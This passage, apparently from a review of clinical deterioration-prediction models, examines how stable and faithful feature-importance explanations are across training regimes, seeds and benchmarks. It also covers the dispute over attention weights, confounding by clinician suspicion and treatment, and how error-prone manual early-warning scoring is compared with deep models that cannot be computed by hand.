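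The list of local inputs is also hard to distinguish from noise. If each hospital had picked its top 100 from the 354 inputs at random, about 95 inputs would have appeared on exactly one hospital's list, so a place on only one list is weak evidence of anything. A given input would have had about one chance in 7,000 of appearing on all seven lists, so a place on every list is good evidence that an input carries information. Supporting the claim about local habits would require retraining each hospital's model several times and showing that the same local inputs returned.

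The federated models ranked more drugs among their ten leading inputs than the pooled models did, which is odd if federated training favours what hospitals have in common. The way the models were fitted may explain this. For logistic regression in the 24-hour setting, AUROC across the hospitals ranged from 0.672 to 0.742 with pooled training and from 0.742 to 0.834 with federated training, although both used the same hospitals' data. Rajendran and colleagues noted that the federated weights were closer to zero, as they would be in a more constrained model. Tertulino and colleagues, who treated every method alike in 49 hospitals from the same database, found that federated training only matched centralised training. They predicted death in hospital, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a difference in fitting could explain both the accuracy gap and the shift towards drugs.

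Sometimes the local model is wrong. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* (Trottet, Doenz and colleagues, 2026) studied about 130,000 children's visits to 92 health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda. Its network, FedMoDN, has a small module for each input, so a facility can train only the modules for the inputs it records. The paper measured importance as the change in predicted probability when an input was left out. At one facility, the local model emphasised neck stiffness and age when predicting anaemia and malaria, while the federated model relied on haemoglobin for anaemia and on the malaria test for malaria.

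In this case the disagreement was noise, and combining data removed it. The facility had very few children with either diagnosis, and its local model also predicted both diagnoses poorly. The researchers could tell which ranking was right because haemoglobin practically defines anaemia and a malaria test is meant to detect malaria, which is why they chose these diagnoses as easy checks. No vital sign is tied as closely to deterioration in general. The example therefore shows that a model can fail on sparse data and rank its inputs implausibly as a result, but it can't show which of two equally accurate deterioration models has the better ranking.

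A closer test would use sequence models. Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning*, trained the same LSTM locally, federally and centrally for seven intensive care units in one Boston hospital. They compared the models on accuracy and on how early each recognised sepsis. The same three sets of models, each trained from several seeds, would be a good basis for comparing rankings.

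### A different outcome or time window

Some disagreement between rankings is a good sign when the models predict different outcomes. In the study by Millarch and colleagues, the transferred network predicting death ranked age, injury severity and consciousness highest. A similar network predicting stays longer than two days put injury severity well ahead, followed by leg injuries and age. A broken leg can keep a patient in hospital without threatening their life, so it would be more worrying if leg injuries had the same importance for both outcomes.

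The time window has a subtler effect. Rajendran and colleagues listed the ten leading inputs of the pooled neural network in two settings for kidney injury, 24 hours and 48 hours. The table groups them by measurement:

| Measurement | 24-hour setting | 48-hour setting |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Last, lowest | Last |
| Haemoglobin | First | First, highest |
| Carbon dioxide in the blood | Lowest | First, highest |
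| Potassium | Highest | Lowest |
| Systolic pressure | Last | Last |
| Furosemide, a diuretic | Given | Given |
| On one list only | Haematocrit, bicarbonate, calcium | Urea, platelets |

Only four of the ten exact inputs appear on both lists, but six appear on both when inputs are grouped by measurement. Haematocrit, which is only on the 24-hour list, is also closely related to haemoglobin. Much of the apparent change is one summary of a test replacing another, as expected with correlated inputs. High potassium matters over one day and low potassium over two, but this difference may not need a clinical explanation, because without repeated seeds there is no reason to think it would survive retraining.

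### Can equally accurate models rightly use different inputs?

One doctor may recognise a deteriorating patient by their breathing and another by their pulse and colour. If both are right equally often, neither has the wrong reasons. The same could hold for models trained with different seeds, in which case it would be a mistake to expect their rankings to match or to treat the difference as a defect.

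Statisticians call the existence of many equally good but different models the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) used four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion, to compare similarly accurate models, and found that the models could rely on different features. Larger sets of good models didn't necessarily differ more in the features they relied on. Developers therefore can't infer from accuracy results how much their explanations will vary, and have to compare the explanations directly.

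*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues for measuring how much every good model depends on each variable. Suppose the importance of respiratory rate ranges from 0.04 to 0.10 across all the accurate models a developer can find, while that of temperature ranges from 0 to 0.08. All of these models use respiratory rate, while some don't use temperature, even though it may rank first in others. These ranges are a better guide to the information in the vital signs than one model's ranking could be.

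The reply is convincing but limited, because equal accuracy on past patients doesn't guarantee equal behaviour later. When the time of day and the test orders shifted, the patients whose decisions changed differed from one copy of the kidney-injury model to another. If a hospital moves its morning blood round, the patients whose alarms change could therefore depend on which copy it installed. For the clinician, "respiratory rate ranked first" is a fact about the installed model, and it is evidence about patients only if other good models also depend on respiratory rate.

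### A fair comparison

To test whether a training regime changes the ranking, developers have to hold constant everything else that could change it. They should explain all the models on the same test patients, because even a single model's ranking can differ when averaged over Boston patients rather than Shanghai patients. They should also use the same reference input for every model. If each hospital's model uses its own patients' average as the reference, that difference alone can reverse the order of two inputs, as it did in the toy heart-rate score. If the reference is a random sample of patients, a larger sample gives steadier ranks.

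A team therefore needs to train models with several seeds under each regime. Suppose it trains ten local models and ten transferred ones. The average Spearman correlation between rankings is 0.65 for two local models, 0.70 for two transferred models and 0.64 for a local and a transferred model. Transfer has then changed the rankings little more than a new seed would. If the correlation between local and transferred models were 0.30, the regime would clearly matter. Comparing one local model with one transferred model isn't enough, because a correlation of 0.64 could reflect either a real change or ordinary variation between seeds.

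The team can test the difference by shuffling the labels "local" and "transferred" among the models and checking how often a random division separates the rankings at least as well as the real one. Three seeds per regime allow only ten distinct divisions into equal groups, so the p-value can't go below 0.1. Five seeds allow 126 divisions, which lowers the minimum to 0.008. Settling the order of two closely matched inputs takes more seeds. By Caraker and colleagues' formula, if the gap between two inputs is half its standard deviation across seeds, a developer has to average over 11 models to reduce the chance of getting the order wrong to 5%.

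The models should also be about equally accurate, or the comparison may only show that one of them failed, as happened at the African health facility. Developers should tune and select them by the same rule. Tertulino and colleagues set a good example by running ten seeds, testing all methods on the same test set within each seed, and using one selection rule throughout. In their federation of care units, choosing the best training round instead of the last changed the AUROC by up to 0.084, while the leading method beat the runner-up by no more than 0.008. A ranking taken from a badly chosen round could be misleading in the same way.

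The published ranking should come with intervals. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a study of patients after fracture surgery, fitted its models on 50 different divisions of the data and reported each input's average rank, the standard deviation of that rank and how often the input reached the top five. The developer of a deterioration model could similarly report, for example, that respiratory rate came first or second in 19 of 20 retrained models, while temperature ranged from second to fifth.

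Such intervals have to come from retraining. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports that five leading inputs stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 random resamples of 165 children. The procedure it describes recalculates SHAP values for the chosen model on each resample, with no step for fitting the model again, so the result doesn't contradict the unstable rankings above. It shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a handful of children, but a hospital that updates its model every year would also want to know whether the ranking will survive the next update.

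## Does an importance ranking describe what the model really does?

A ranking that remains stable when the model is retrained may still misdescribe the model. Developers can't check it against the right answer because they can't see directly what a network with half a million weights does with a pulse of 112. They use indirect tests instead, and each can pass a poor explanation or fail a good one.

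### Removing the top-ranked readings

The most common test is deletion. A program replaces the readings that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values and runs the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the predicted risk should change a lot, while replacing the lowest-ranked readings should change it little. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.62. Replacing the ten highest-ranked readings lowers it to 0.30, and replacing the ten lowest-ranked lowers it to 0.60. The first drop, 0.32, is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and the second, 0.02, is its sufficiency. An insertion test starts from a chart of neutral values and restores the highest-ranked readings first, which should quickly bring the risk back to 0.62.

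The main weakness of both tests is that they create patient charts unlike any in the model's training data. A program might replace a run of pulse readings near 130 with the ward average of 80 but leave a temperature of 39.5 °C and a respiratory rate of 32. If it uses random noise instead, the pulse might jump from 60 to 125 and back within two hours. The model didn't learn how to respond to such charts in training, so its output may change because the chart is strange rather than because important information is missing. The strangeness can even raise the predicted risk, which makes an accurate ranking look wrong.

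One remedy, called ROAR, removes the top-ranked inputs from the training data too and trains a new model on what remains. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the new model may not work like the old one. If oxygen saturation carries much the same information as respiratory rate, the new model can use it instead and lose no accuracy, even if the old model relied entirely on respiratory rate. Turbé and colleagues instead add noise to a random share of each series, up to 80%, during the original training, so their models have already been trained on corrupted data when the deletion test begins. This works well for a research team, but a hospital that has bought a finished model would have to retrain it to use this method.

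The choice of replacement values also affects the result. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared SHAP explanations that used zero as the reference input with ones that used an average. The tests mostly agreed on which was better, but in one case the zero reference scored better under two ways of corrupting the data and worse under two others. Deletion also favours occlusion, because occlusion ranks readings by replacing them, which is much the same operation as the test.

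### Scrambling the weights and planting a signal

Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and recalculates the attribution map. The map should change, because the randomized model has learned nothing about patients. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* reports that maps from random networks can look much like those from trained ones. Such maps mainly show the input. Gradient times input could easily have this problem on a hospital chart, because it multiplies each gradient by the reading itself, so an extreme reading can stand out whatever the weights are.

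Scrambling the model's weights detects only gross failures. A map that changes when the weights are scrambled depends on the model in some way, but it may still highlight the wrong vital sign.

Researchers can approximate a correct answer to check explanations against by planting a signal at a known place in artificial data. They train a model to detect the signal, then check whether the explanation points to it. But the model may not use the whole signal. If a planted rise in pulse lasts six hours, the model might use only the first hour. An explanation that highlights only that hour would be faithful but would score badly for missing the other five.

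### What the benchmarks found

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, made 70 artificial datasets, typically with 50 variables at 50 time steps. They added a constant to selected cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. They then applied ten attribution methods to LSTMs, temporal convolutional networks and transformers that classified the data with over 95% accuracy.

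Most combinations of network and method failed to find the planted cells reliably. For LSTMs, removing the top-ranked cells had no clearly greater effect than removing cells at random. The methods often found the right time steps but then marked nearly every variable at those steps as important. On a hospital chart, they would pick out the right hour but the wrong vital signs. The methods that produced the steepest falls in accuracy when their top-ranked cells were deleted tended to be the worst at locating the signal.

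Ismail and colleagues substantially improved the attribution maps by scoring time and variables separately. Their procedure masks each time step and measures how much the attributions change, then does the same for each variable within the important steps. The final score is the time step's score multiplied by the variable's score.

Turbé and colleagues criticised this benchmark because a model could detect a constant shift from an average without learning anything about the order of events. They built artificial data in which timing mattered and added two real datasets, one of them electrocardiograms (ECGs). The table shows how five of their six methods scored on the ECGs. The score measures how far the model's output falls as the program removes the top-ranked readings, so higher is better. DeepLIFT-SHAP passes differences from several reference inputs back through the layers, and Shapley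 sampling averages over random orders of adding the inputs.

| Method | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT-SHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random order | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

DeepLIFT-SHAP ranked first on the convolutional network but was one of the weakest methods on the LSTM, so a method's success with one network is poor evidence that it will work with another. KernelSHAP did worse than a random order in four of the nine combinations of network and dataset. Turbé and colleagues also found that no method's attributions matched the readings' relative effects on the output. The attributions could be used to rank the readings, but a reading with an attribution of 0.1 out of 1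 did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. A display that assigns 25% of a patient's risk to respiratory rate is therefore more precise than these results justify.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report mixed results. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, scored explanations on eight artificial datasets both by deletion and by how well they located a planted signal. The explanations located the signal better for the class with the stronger or longer signal in seven datasets, but scored better on deletion for the other class in six. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so a good deletion score was weak evidence that an explanation had found the signal. Each series had only one variable and one planted pattern, and the models may have needed only part of that pattern.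 Still, if the tests disagree on data this simple, deletion scores on hospital data deserve caution.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested six methods on hospital records from Boston. They trained three networks to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), giving nine network-task pairs. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, not ward vital signs. They scored each method by multiplying its comprehensiveness by one minus its sufficiency. For the patient in the earlier example, the score would be 0.32 × 0.98, or 0.31.

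Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP beat random rankings in all nine pairs. DeepLIFT lost to random rankings in three pairs, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one patient. GIM, a gradient method designed for language models, lost in two. The Chefer method, which weights attention by its gradient, gave the best results, but it works only on networks with attention layers. In the six pairs with such networks, it beat random rankings every time and integrated gradients four times. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. KernelSHAP would have taken about 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the death task.

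KernelSHAP did well in the tests by Fan and colleagues but badly in those by Turbé and colleagues. The two studies used different data and networks, and Fan and colleagues relied on ordinary deletion, so charts unlike the training data may have affected their scores. Beating a random ranking is also a low standard. Integrated gradients did reasonably well in both studies, so they are a sensible first choice for an LSTM. A developer who publishes a ranking should still test the method on the model being explained.

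All of these scores are averages, but a clinician looks at one patient at a time. A method can have a good average even if removing the "important" readings barely changes the output for some samples. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore plots how far the output falls for each sample.

### Maps that cover the wrong hours

None of these benchmarks covers the usual situation on a monitor, where the model makes a new prediction every few minutes. Yadav and Subbian compared 14 methods in this setting. Their model predicts whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. They defined failure as a lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or any use of drugs that support the circulation. The model, a small transformer with 28,600 weights, reached an AUROC of 0.97 and an AUPRC of 0.68. A causal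 mask prevents each prediction from using later readings.

Even so, the occlusion, ablation and permutation maps gave importance to observations made after the prediction. (Ablation replaces each input with a reference value.) Such maps can't be faithful to a causal model. If a lactate result arrives at noon, changing it can't alter the model's prediction for eleven o'clock, so its true importance is zero. The fault must lie in the explanation procedure or in the mask. For example, the program may replace a block of readings from both sides of eleven o'clock and attribute the change in the prediction to the whole block. Yadav and Subbian warn that, in such maps, future information influences the interpretation of past events. A clinician reviewing a case could wrongly conclude that the noon result had triggered the eleven o'clock alarm.

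The gradient and SHAP methods had the opposite problem. They gave the most importance to the current time step and almost none to earlier hours. Yadav and Subbian treat this as a flaw because it hides how the patient's condition developed. But the maps might be right. The current lactate and blood pressure largely define circulatory failure, so the model may make little use of older readings. Deleting the earlier hours and checking whether the prediction changes would help settle this. The maps also come from patients who were already in failure, whereas the model's task is to predict failure before it starts.

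The methods designed for time series had other faults. Temporal integrated gradients gave most of the importance to one or two variables, and the amount stayed nearly constant. FIT's importance scores jumped abruptly, perhaps because it compares predictions one time step at a time. RETAIN's attention weights varied little and became large only after the failure had begun.

Yadav and Subbian propose learned masks, combined with a causal model, as the solution. One mask covers the whole stay, and developers can add penalties, for example to keep the replacement values realistic. The maps from Dynamask and ExtremalMask looked best, but the researchers judged them by eye in only two patients and ran no tests with deletion or a planted signal. They preferred smooth maps because patients usually change slowly, so smoothness tests whether a map is plausible. A model may respond abruptly to a new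 lactate result, and a faithful map would then jump too. They intend their work to help developers debug models and leave bedside use to later research.

Smoothness over time is easier to measure than faithfulness. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) define a reliability index as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after a small disturbance or from one time step to the next. Because the index measures only stability, they present it as an addition to faithfulness tests.

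### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights don't explain predictions, even though they seem to avoid these problems because the model itself calculates and uses them. They studied networks that process text, including LSTMs trained to identify diabetes or distinguish types of anaemia from hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention weights show importance, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

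Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients. In the two hospital tasks, the average Kendall correlation between them was between 0.38 and 0.47. When they searched for very different weights that left the output unchanged, they often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but a set that emphasised "was" gave the same score of 0.01.

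For example, suppose an LSTM's summaries of the patient at 3 a.m. and 4 a.m. would each lead to a predicted risk of 0.6. Any weighted average of the two summaries also gives 0.6, whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse. A display of the weights would highlight 3 a.m. in the first case and 4 a.m. in the second.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had made the task too easy. They had altered the weights separately for each text, after training, although a real network calculates its weights from learned parameters that must work for every text. The existence of another explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests:

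- *Equal weights.* They retrained the networks with every word weighted equally. For diabetes, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. For two sets of news articles it barely changed, so attention there was unnecessary and couldn't explain much.
- *New seeds.* They trained eight more copies of each network from different seeds to see how much attention varies anyway. For discharge summaries without diabetes, it already varied considerably.
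- *A trained rival.* They trained a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention. This was possible, though the weights could not differ as much as those of Jain and Wallace.
- *Reuse.* They gave the attention weights to a simpler network that read each word separately. For diabetes, it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the rival's and 0.404 with equal weights. For anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original ones.

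The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention usually contains information about which words matter. They also confirmed that a network can sometimes make the same predictions with different attention, and they cautioned anyone looking for a single faithful account of a model. In their view, whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible.

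For deterioration models that display attention, such as the Oxford DEWS and DeepSOFA, the dispute suggests treating a highlighted hour as a place to look, not as the reason for the alarm. Vital signs may make the problem worse, because an LSTM's summaries of neighbouring hours are likely to be more alike than its summaries of neighbouring words. Developers could run the equal-weights and new-seeds tests on their own models. If accuracy stays the same with equal weights, they should drop the display. They could also combine each weight with its gradient, which reflects how much the output would change if that weight changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites evidence that this predicts importance better than attention alone, and the success of the Chefer method on hospital records is consistent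 with this.

### Inputs that help define the outcome

Faithfulness tests are laborious, and developers more often check whether a ranking is plausible, meaning that it makes medical sense. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (November 2026) scores faithfulness and plausibility separately. It measures faithfulness by deletion, and plausibility by how well the top-ranked readings match those that indicate severe organ failure under SOFA. Keeping the scores apart is good practice, because a program that highlighted every severe SOFA value would do very well on plausibility without running the model.

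A ranking can also be faithful and sensible yet reveal little. *Early Prediction of Multi-Label Care Escalation Triggers in the Intensive Care Unit* (Bukhari, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used the first 24 hours of 85,242 intensive care stays to predict four kinds of deterioration over the next two days. In its best model, which used boosted decision trees, the latest creatinine had a permutation importance of 0.394 for kidney compromise, and the next most important input, oxygen saturation, had 0.003.

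Bukhari and colleagues defined kidney compromise as a rise in creatinine of more than 0.3 mg/dL and a peak above 1.2. A patient who starts at 1.5 therefore meets the definition after a rise of just over 0.3, while one who starts at 0.7 needs a rise of more than 0.5. The starting value would help predict the outcome even if it revealed nothing else about the kidneys. Bukhari and colleagues acknowledge the link with the definition but take the result as support for their definitions and for the model's interpretability. The result is better evidence that the model depends almost entirely on one blood test. The Danish kidney model had the same circularity, but it was less obvious because creatinine was one of several leading inputs.

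Their definition of the neurological outcome makes its importance ranking hard to interpret. The outcome included both falls in consciousness and any event in which staff monitored a patient's sedation. The top-ranked input was maximum heart rate, with an importance of 0.058. It may rank first because it is a sign of neurological decline, or because it identifies patients whom staff were likely to sedate.

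An implausible ranking is also hard to interpret. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a comparison by Stenwig and colleagues of several models that predict death in intensive care. The models' SHAP rankings often disagreed with each other and with medical theory. The rankings may have misrepresented good models, or they may have accurately represented models that had learned something odd. Doctors can't tell which happened by judging whether a ranking looks right.

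### Inputs that record concern

An input may also rank high because it shows that staff were already worried. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that predict deterioration from the tests, treatments and notes that a clinician's suspicion produces. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, and the order itself then predicts sepsis. The order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so this isn't the familiar error of training on information from the future. But the model may add little to what the doctor already suspects, and the signal is missing when nobody has noticed the problem.

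Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals have used. The AUROC was 0.62 when the evaluators included every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. This exclusion also changes which patients and times are evaluated, so the whole drop can't be attributed to clinicians' judgement. Another study, of about 42.9 million hospital stays, found that models using only administrative data and the care team's activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed nearly as well as published models built on full records.

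The problem doesn't affect every model equally. An updated version of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across hospitals, and it still had 0.80 to 0.90 when evaluators counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Hospitals therefore have to test each model separately.

An importance ranking is a poor way to find this shortcut. Lactate at the top of a list looks physiologically sensible whether the model responds to the result or to the fact that someone ordered the test. Vital signs are ambiguous in the same way, because a worried nurse measures them more often. Yang and colleagues point out that removing test orders from the inputs is not enough, and that feature importance can't establish how much a prediction depends on clinicians' judgement. They recommend tracing how each important input got into the record and measuring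 the model's performance before the first documented suspicion or test order. Developers should then repeat the analysis with other reasonable markers of suspicion, since nobody records the moment a clinician first becomes worried. The proposed check addresses the problem directly, but the article supports it with other researchers' results and doesn't test it.

### What an imperfect explanation can still do

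Developers can reasonably reply that they need a tool for finding faults, which doesn't have to be right every time. *AI-driven analysis by identifying risk factors of VL relapse*, a study of a parasitic infection in people with HIV, summarises a widely cited argument by Ghassemi and colleagues that current explanation methods can't offer reassurance about individual decisions but are valuable for troubleshooting models and auditing systems.

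Turbé and colleagues trained networks on ECG data to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Shapley sampling highlighted a feature of the tracing that cardiologists also use. It also showed that the model relied almost entirely on one ECG lead, although doctors commonly check others as well. An accuracy score would not have revealed this. A developer who knows about it can test the model with that lead noisy or missing, and retrain it if it fails.

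The creatinine result is useful in the same way, because an auditor who sees 0.394 followed by 0.003 can ask whether the hospital needs a model or could just monitor creatinine.

An explanation method can be good enough for auditing a model but not for use on the ward. An auditor uses the explanation only to start an investigation. If a ranking suggests that the model depends on the time of measurement, the auditor can shift the times in thousands of records and see whether the alarms change. A false lead wastes only a few hours of work. A doctor responding to one patient's alarm can't run that experiment and may act on the explanation as it stands.

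An unfaithful explanation can hide a real fault or suggest a false one, so an audit that finds nothing wrong doesn't prove that the model is sound. The case for auditing rests mostly on examples like the ECG model. Stronger evidence would come from planting known faults in deterioration models and counting how many of them auditors find with and without attributions.

### Importance is not cause

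Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes how the model's output depends on the inputs, not how the patient's outcome depends on them. Paracetamol might lower an infected patient's temperature from 38.3 °C to 37.9 °C. That would remove a point from the NEWS2 score and could lower a neural network's predicted risk, but it wouldn't treat the infection. An opioid can slow a patient's breathing, which may improve the score while making the patient less safe.

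Treatment can reverse the apparent effect of a vital sign. Suppose patients with very low blood pressure have a 40% risk of death if untreated, but staff treat all of them immediately and only 10% die. Patients with slightly low pressure get no treatment, and 15% die. A model trained on these records would learn that very low pressure carries less risk than slightly low pressure, and a faithful attribution would show very low pressure reducing the predicted risk. That lower risk would be correct for patients who receive the usual treatment, but a doctor who took it as a reason to withhold treatment could cause a death.

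Changing an input and rerunning the model doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only how the model responds. To find out whether raising blood pressure helps, researchers have to compare similar patients who did and did not receive treatment to raise it, preferably in a randomised trial. The answer may also depend on why the pressure is low. Fluids can save a patient who is bleeding but harm one whose heart is failing, even if the model gives both the same score and ranks blood pressure first for each.

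## Can a clinician recompute a deep model's score or check its explanation by hand?

Most tests of an explanation's faithfulness require running the model many times, which a clinician can't do at the bedside. But a clinician can check a NEWS2 total by hand with only the printed chart and some addition. A hospital that replaces NEWS2 with a deep model loses this check. The check's value depends partly on how accurately people add up the score.

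### How often people get the sum wrong

Clinicians often miscalculate early warning scores, and most of the studies that recorded the direction of the errors found more scores too low than too high. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*. The ward's paper score covered five vital signs and called for an alert when the total reached 4 or any one sign scored 3. Nurses made a mistake in 16.9% of the sets they had fully measured and scored. Across all the sets, 1,554 called for an alerting score, and nurses failed to record one for 515 of these. They also recorded an alerting score for 234 sets that didn't call for one.

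The mistakes clustered where a score is most useful. Nurses got 3.0% of the sets wrong while a patient's total stayed at 0, but 55.3% of the sets where it had just risen from 0. Incomplete sets required an alert about twice as often as complete ones (15.1% against 7.6%), yet nurses were less likely to record the alert when a set was incomplete.

Clifton and colleagues suggest that some of these errors reflected good judgement. When nurses wrongly recorded no alert, the next set of observations was below the alert level 73.2% of the time, against 45.8% after a correctly recorded alert. The nurses may have noticed an improvement before it showed in the score. But the comparison doesn't adjust for how high the score was. One slip can turn a 4 into a 3, and a patient at 4 is more likely than a patient at 8 to be below the threshold next time, so ordinary slips near the threshold would produce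 some of this pattern.

People scoring by hand do no better in a quiet room. In *Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* (2009), 26 nurses each scored ten written cases. They got 58% of the totals right with pen and paper and 96% with a handheld computer. In *Accuracy and Efficiency of Recording Pediatric Early Warning Scores* (Sefton, Lane and colleagues, 2016), 23 staff and students scored five fictional child patients. They got 55.7% right on paper and 94.6% on an electronic device. On paper, 25.2% of their scores were too low and 7.8% were too high. In the other incorrect cases, they chose the chart for the wrong age group or left out the total.

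Scores from real wards show the same gap. *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* reports that accuracy rose from 71% to 100% after a hospital built a calculator into its electronic record. A study by Kolic and colleagues, summarised in the review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, found that NEWS was miscalculated for 18.9% of patients, and more often when the score was high. In a simulation covered by the same review, only 11% of trained nurses calculated MEWS correctly.

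Lockwood, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPEWS*, ran an automatic children's score silently alongside the nurses' own at an American hospital and compared 23,514 pairs of scores. In 86% of cases, the nurses gave at least as many points for breathing as the recorded respiratory rate required. The average total was 0.34 by hand and 0.65 by computer. Not all of that gap is error, because the hospital had revised its normal ranges for the automatic version. Lockwood and colleagues suspect that nurses who aren't worried about a child enter a 0 or 1 without working through the table. If so, the hand score rises only after someone is concerned, which defeats its purpose.

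### Right sum, wrong reading

Calculating a score by computer removes arithmetic errors but not data-entry errors. In the study by Sefton and colleagues, all six wrong electronic scores came from such mistakes, for example an incorrect oxygen requirement.

Some readings are wrong before anyone enters them. Latten, Spek and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*, asked 448 people to count the breaths of a volunteer on video. One video showed 22 breaths a minute, the same rate as the patient in the NEWS2 example. About 66% of the answers would have scored the correct 2 points, 24% would have scored 3 and 10% would have scored 0. With the other readings unchanged, that patient's total would be 7, 8 or 5 respectively, and a total of 5 would lower the response from emergency to urgent. Across all five videos, miscounting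 changed the NEWS points in 18.2% of cases and the MEWS points in 37.1%. Most of these errors raised the score, unlike the arithmetic errors.

Staff sometimes enter a wrong value on purpose. In interviews for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a nurse described rating patients' risk higher than it was so that a doctor would agree to order restraints.

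Cleaning the inputs can take more sophisticated software than calculating the score. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026) compared a program with two specialists who scored 300 days of intensive care by hand. The program's agreement with the specialists was 0.99, on a scale where 1 is identical, and the specialists' agreement with each other was 0.98. Helleberg and colleagues attribute the program's close agreement to their careful handling of the inputs. They used one machine-learning model to remove venous blood samples that staff had labelled as arterial, and another to remove false blood pressure readings. A doctor can recompute the SOFA score from the cleaned values but can't check by hand why the program discarded a reading.

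These results weaken one argument for recomputing a score by hand, that it guards against arithmetic errors, because a computer does that better. The remaining value of manual recomputation is that anyone can trace a total back to its readings and notice that one of them is wrong.

### Five million multiplications

Some developers list the loss of manual calculation as a drawback. *Deep-learning-based risk stratification for mortality of patients with acute myocardial infarction* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that predicts death after a heart attack. Kwon also led the 2018 study of the Korean DEWS. The 2019 paper lists as a limitation that the model "cannot be calculated manually" and is therefore harder to use than older heart-attack scores. It proposes having the electronic record calculate the score.

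That network is tiny by current standards. It has 13 inputs, all taken when the patient arrives, and 102 units in four layers. If the units are spread evenly over the layers, one score takes about 2,300 multiplications. At ten seconds each, doing them by hand would take about six and a half hours.

A sequence model needs far more because it repeats its calculation at every time step. The pDEWS network described by Shin and colleagues has three LSTM layers, each running both forwards and backwards over 20 sets of vital signs. In one direction of one layer, the three gates and the candidate value each need their own weights, so

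multiplications per time step = 4 × width × (number of inputs + width)

where the width is the number of values in the layer's memory. Shin and colleagues don't report the width. The table assumes 64 in each direction, and 64 inputs to the lowest layer. The higher layers have 128 inputs because they receive the results from both directions of the layer below.

| LSTM layer | Inputs | One direction | Both directions |
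|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 64 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Middle | 128 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| Highest | 128 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| Total per time step | | | 262,144 |

Twenty time steps bring the total to 5,242,880 multiplications. That count excludes the layers before and after the LSTMs, and about 38,000 values that someone would have to look up on S-shaped curves. At ten seconds per multiplication, one score would take about 20 months of nonstop work. Halving the assumed width would still leave five months of work, so recomputing the score by hand is impractical at either width. A NEWS2 score, by comparison, takes seven look-ups and six additions.

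Another computer can quickly repeat the calculation. Kwon and colleagues published their model file and code, so a hospital engineer could run stored patient data through a second copy and check that the installed version gives the same scores. This would catch a faulty installation or a corrupted file, but it wouldn't show whether the model predicts well.

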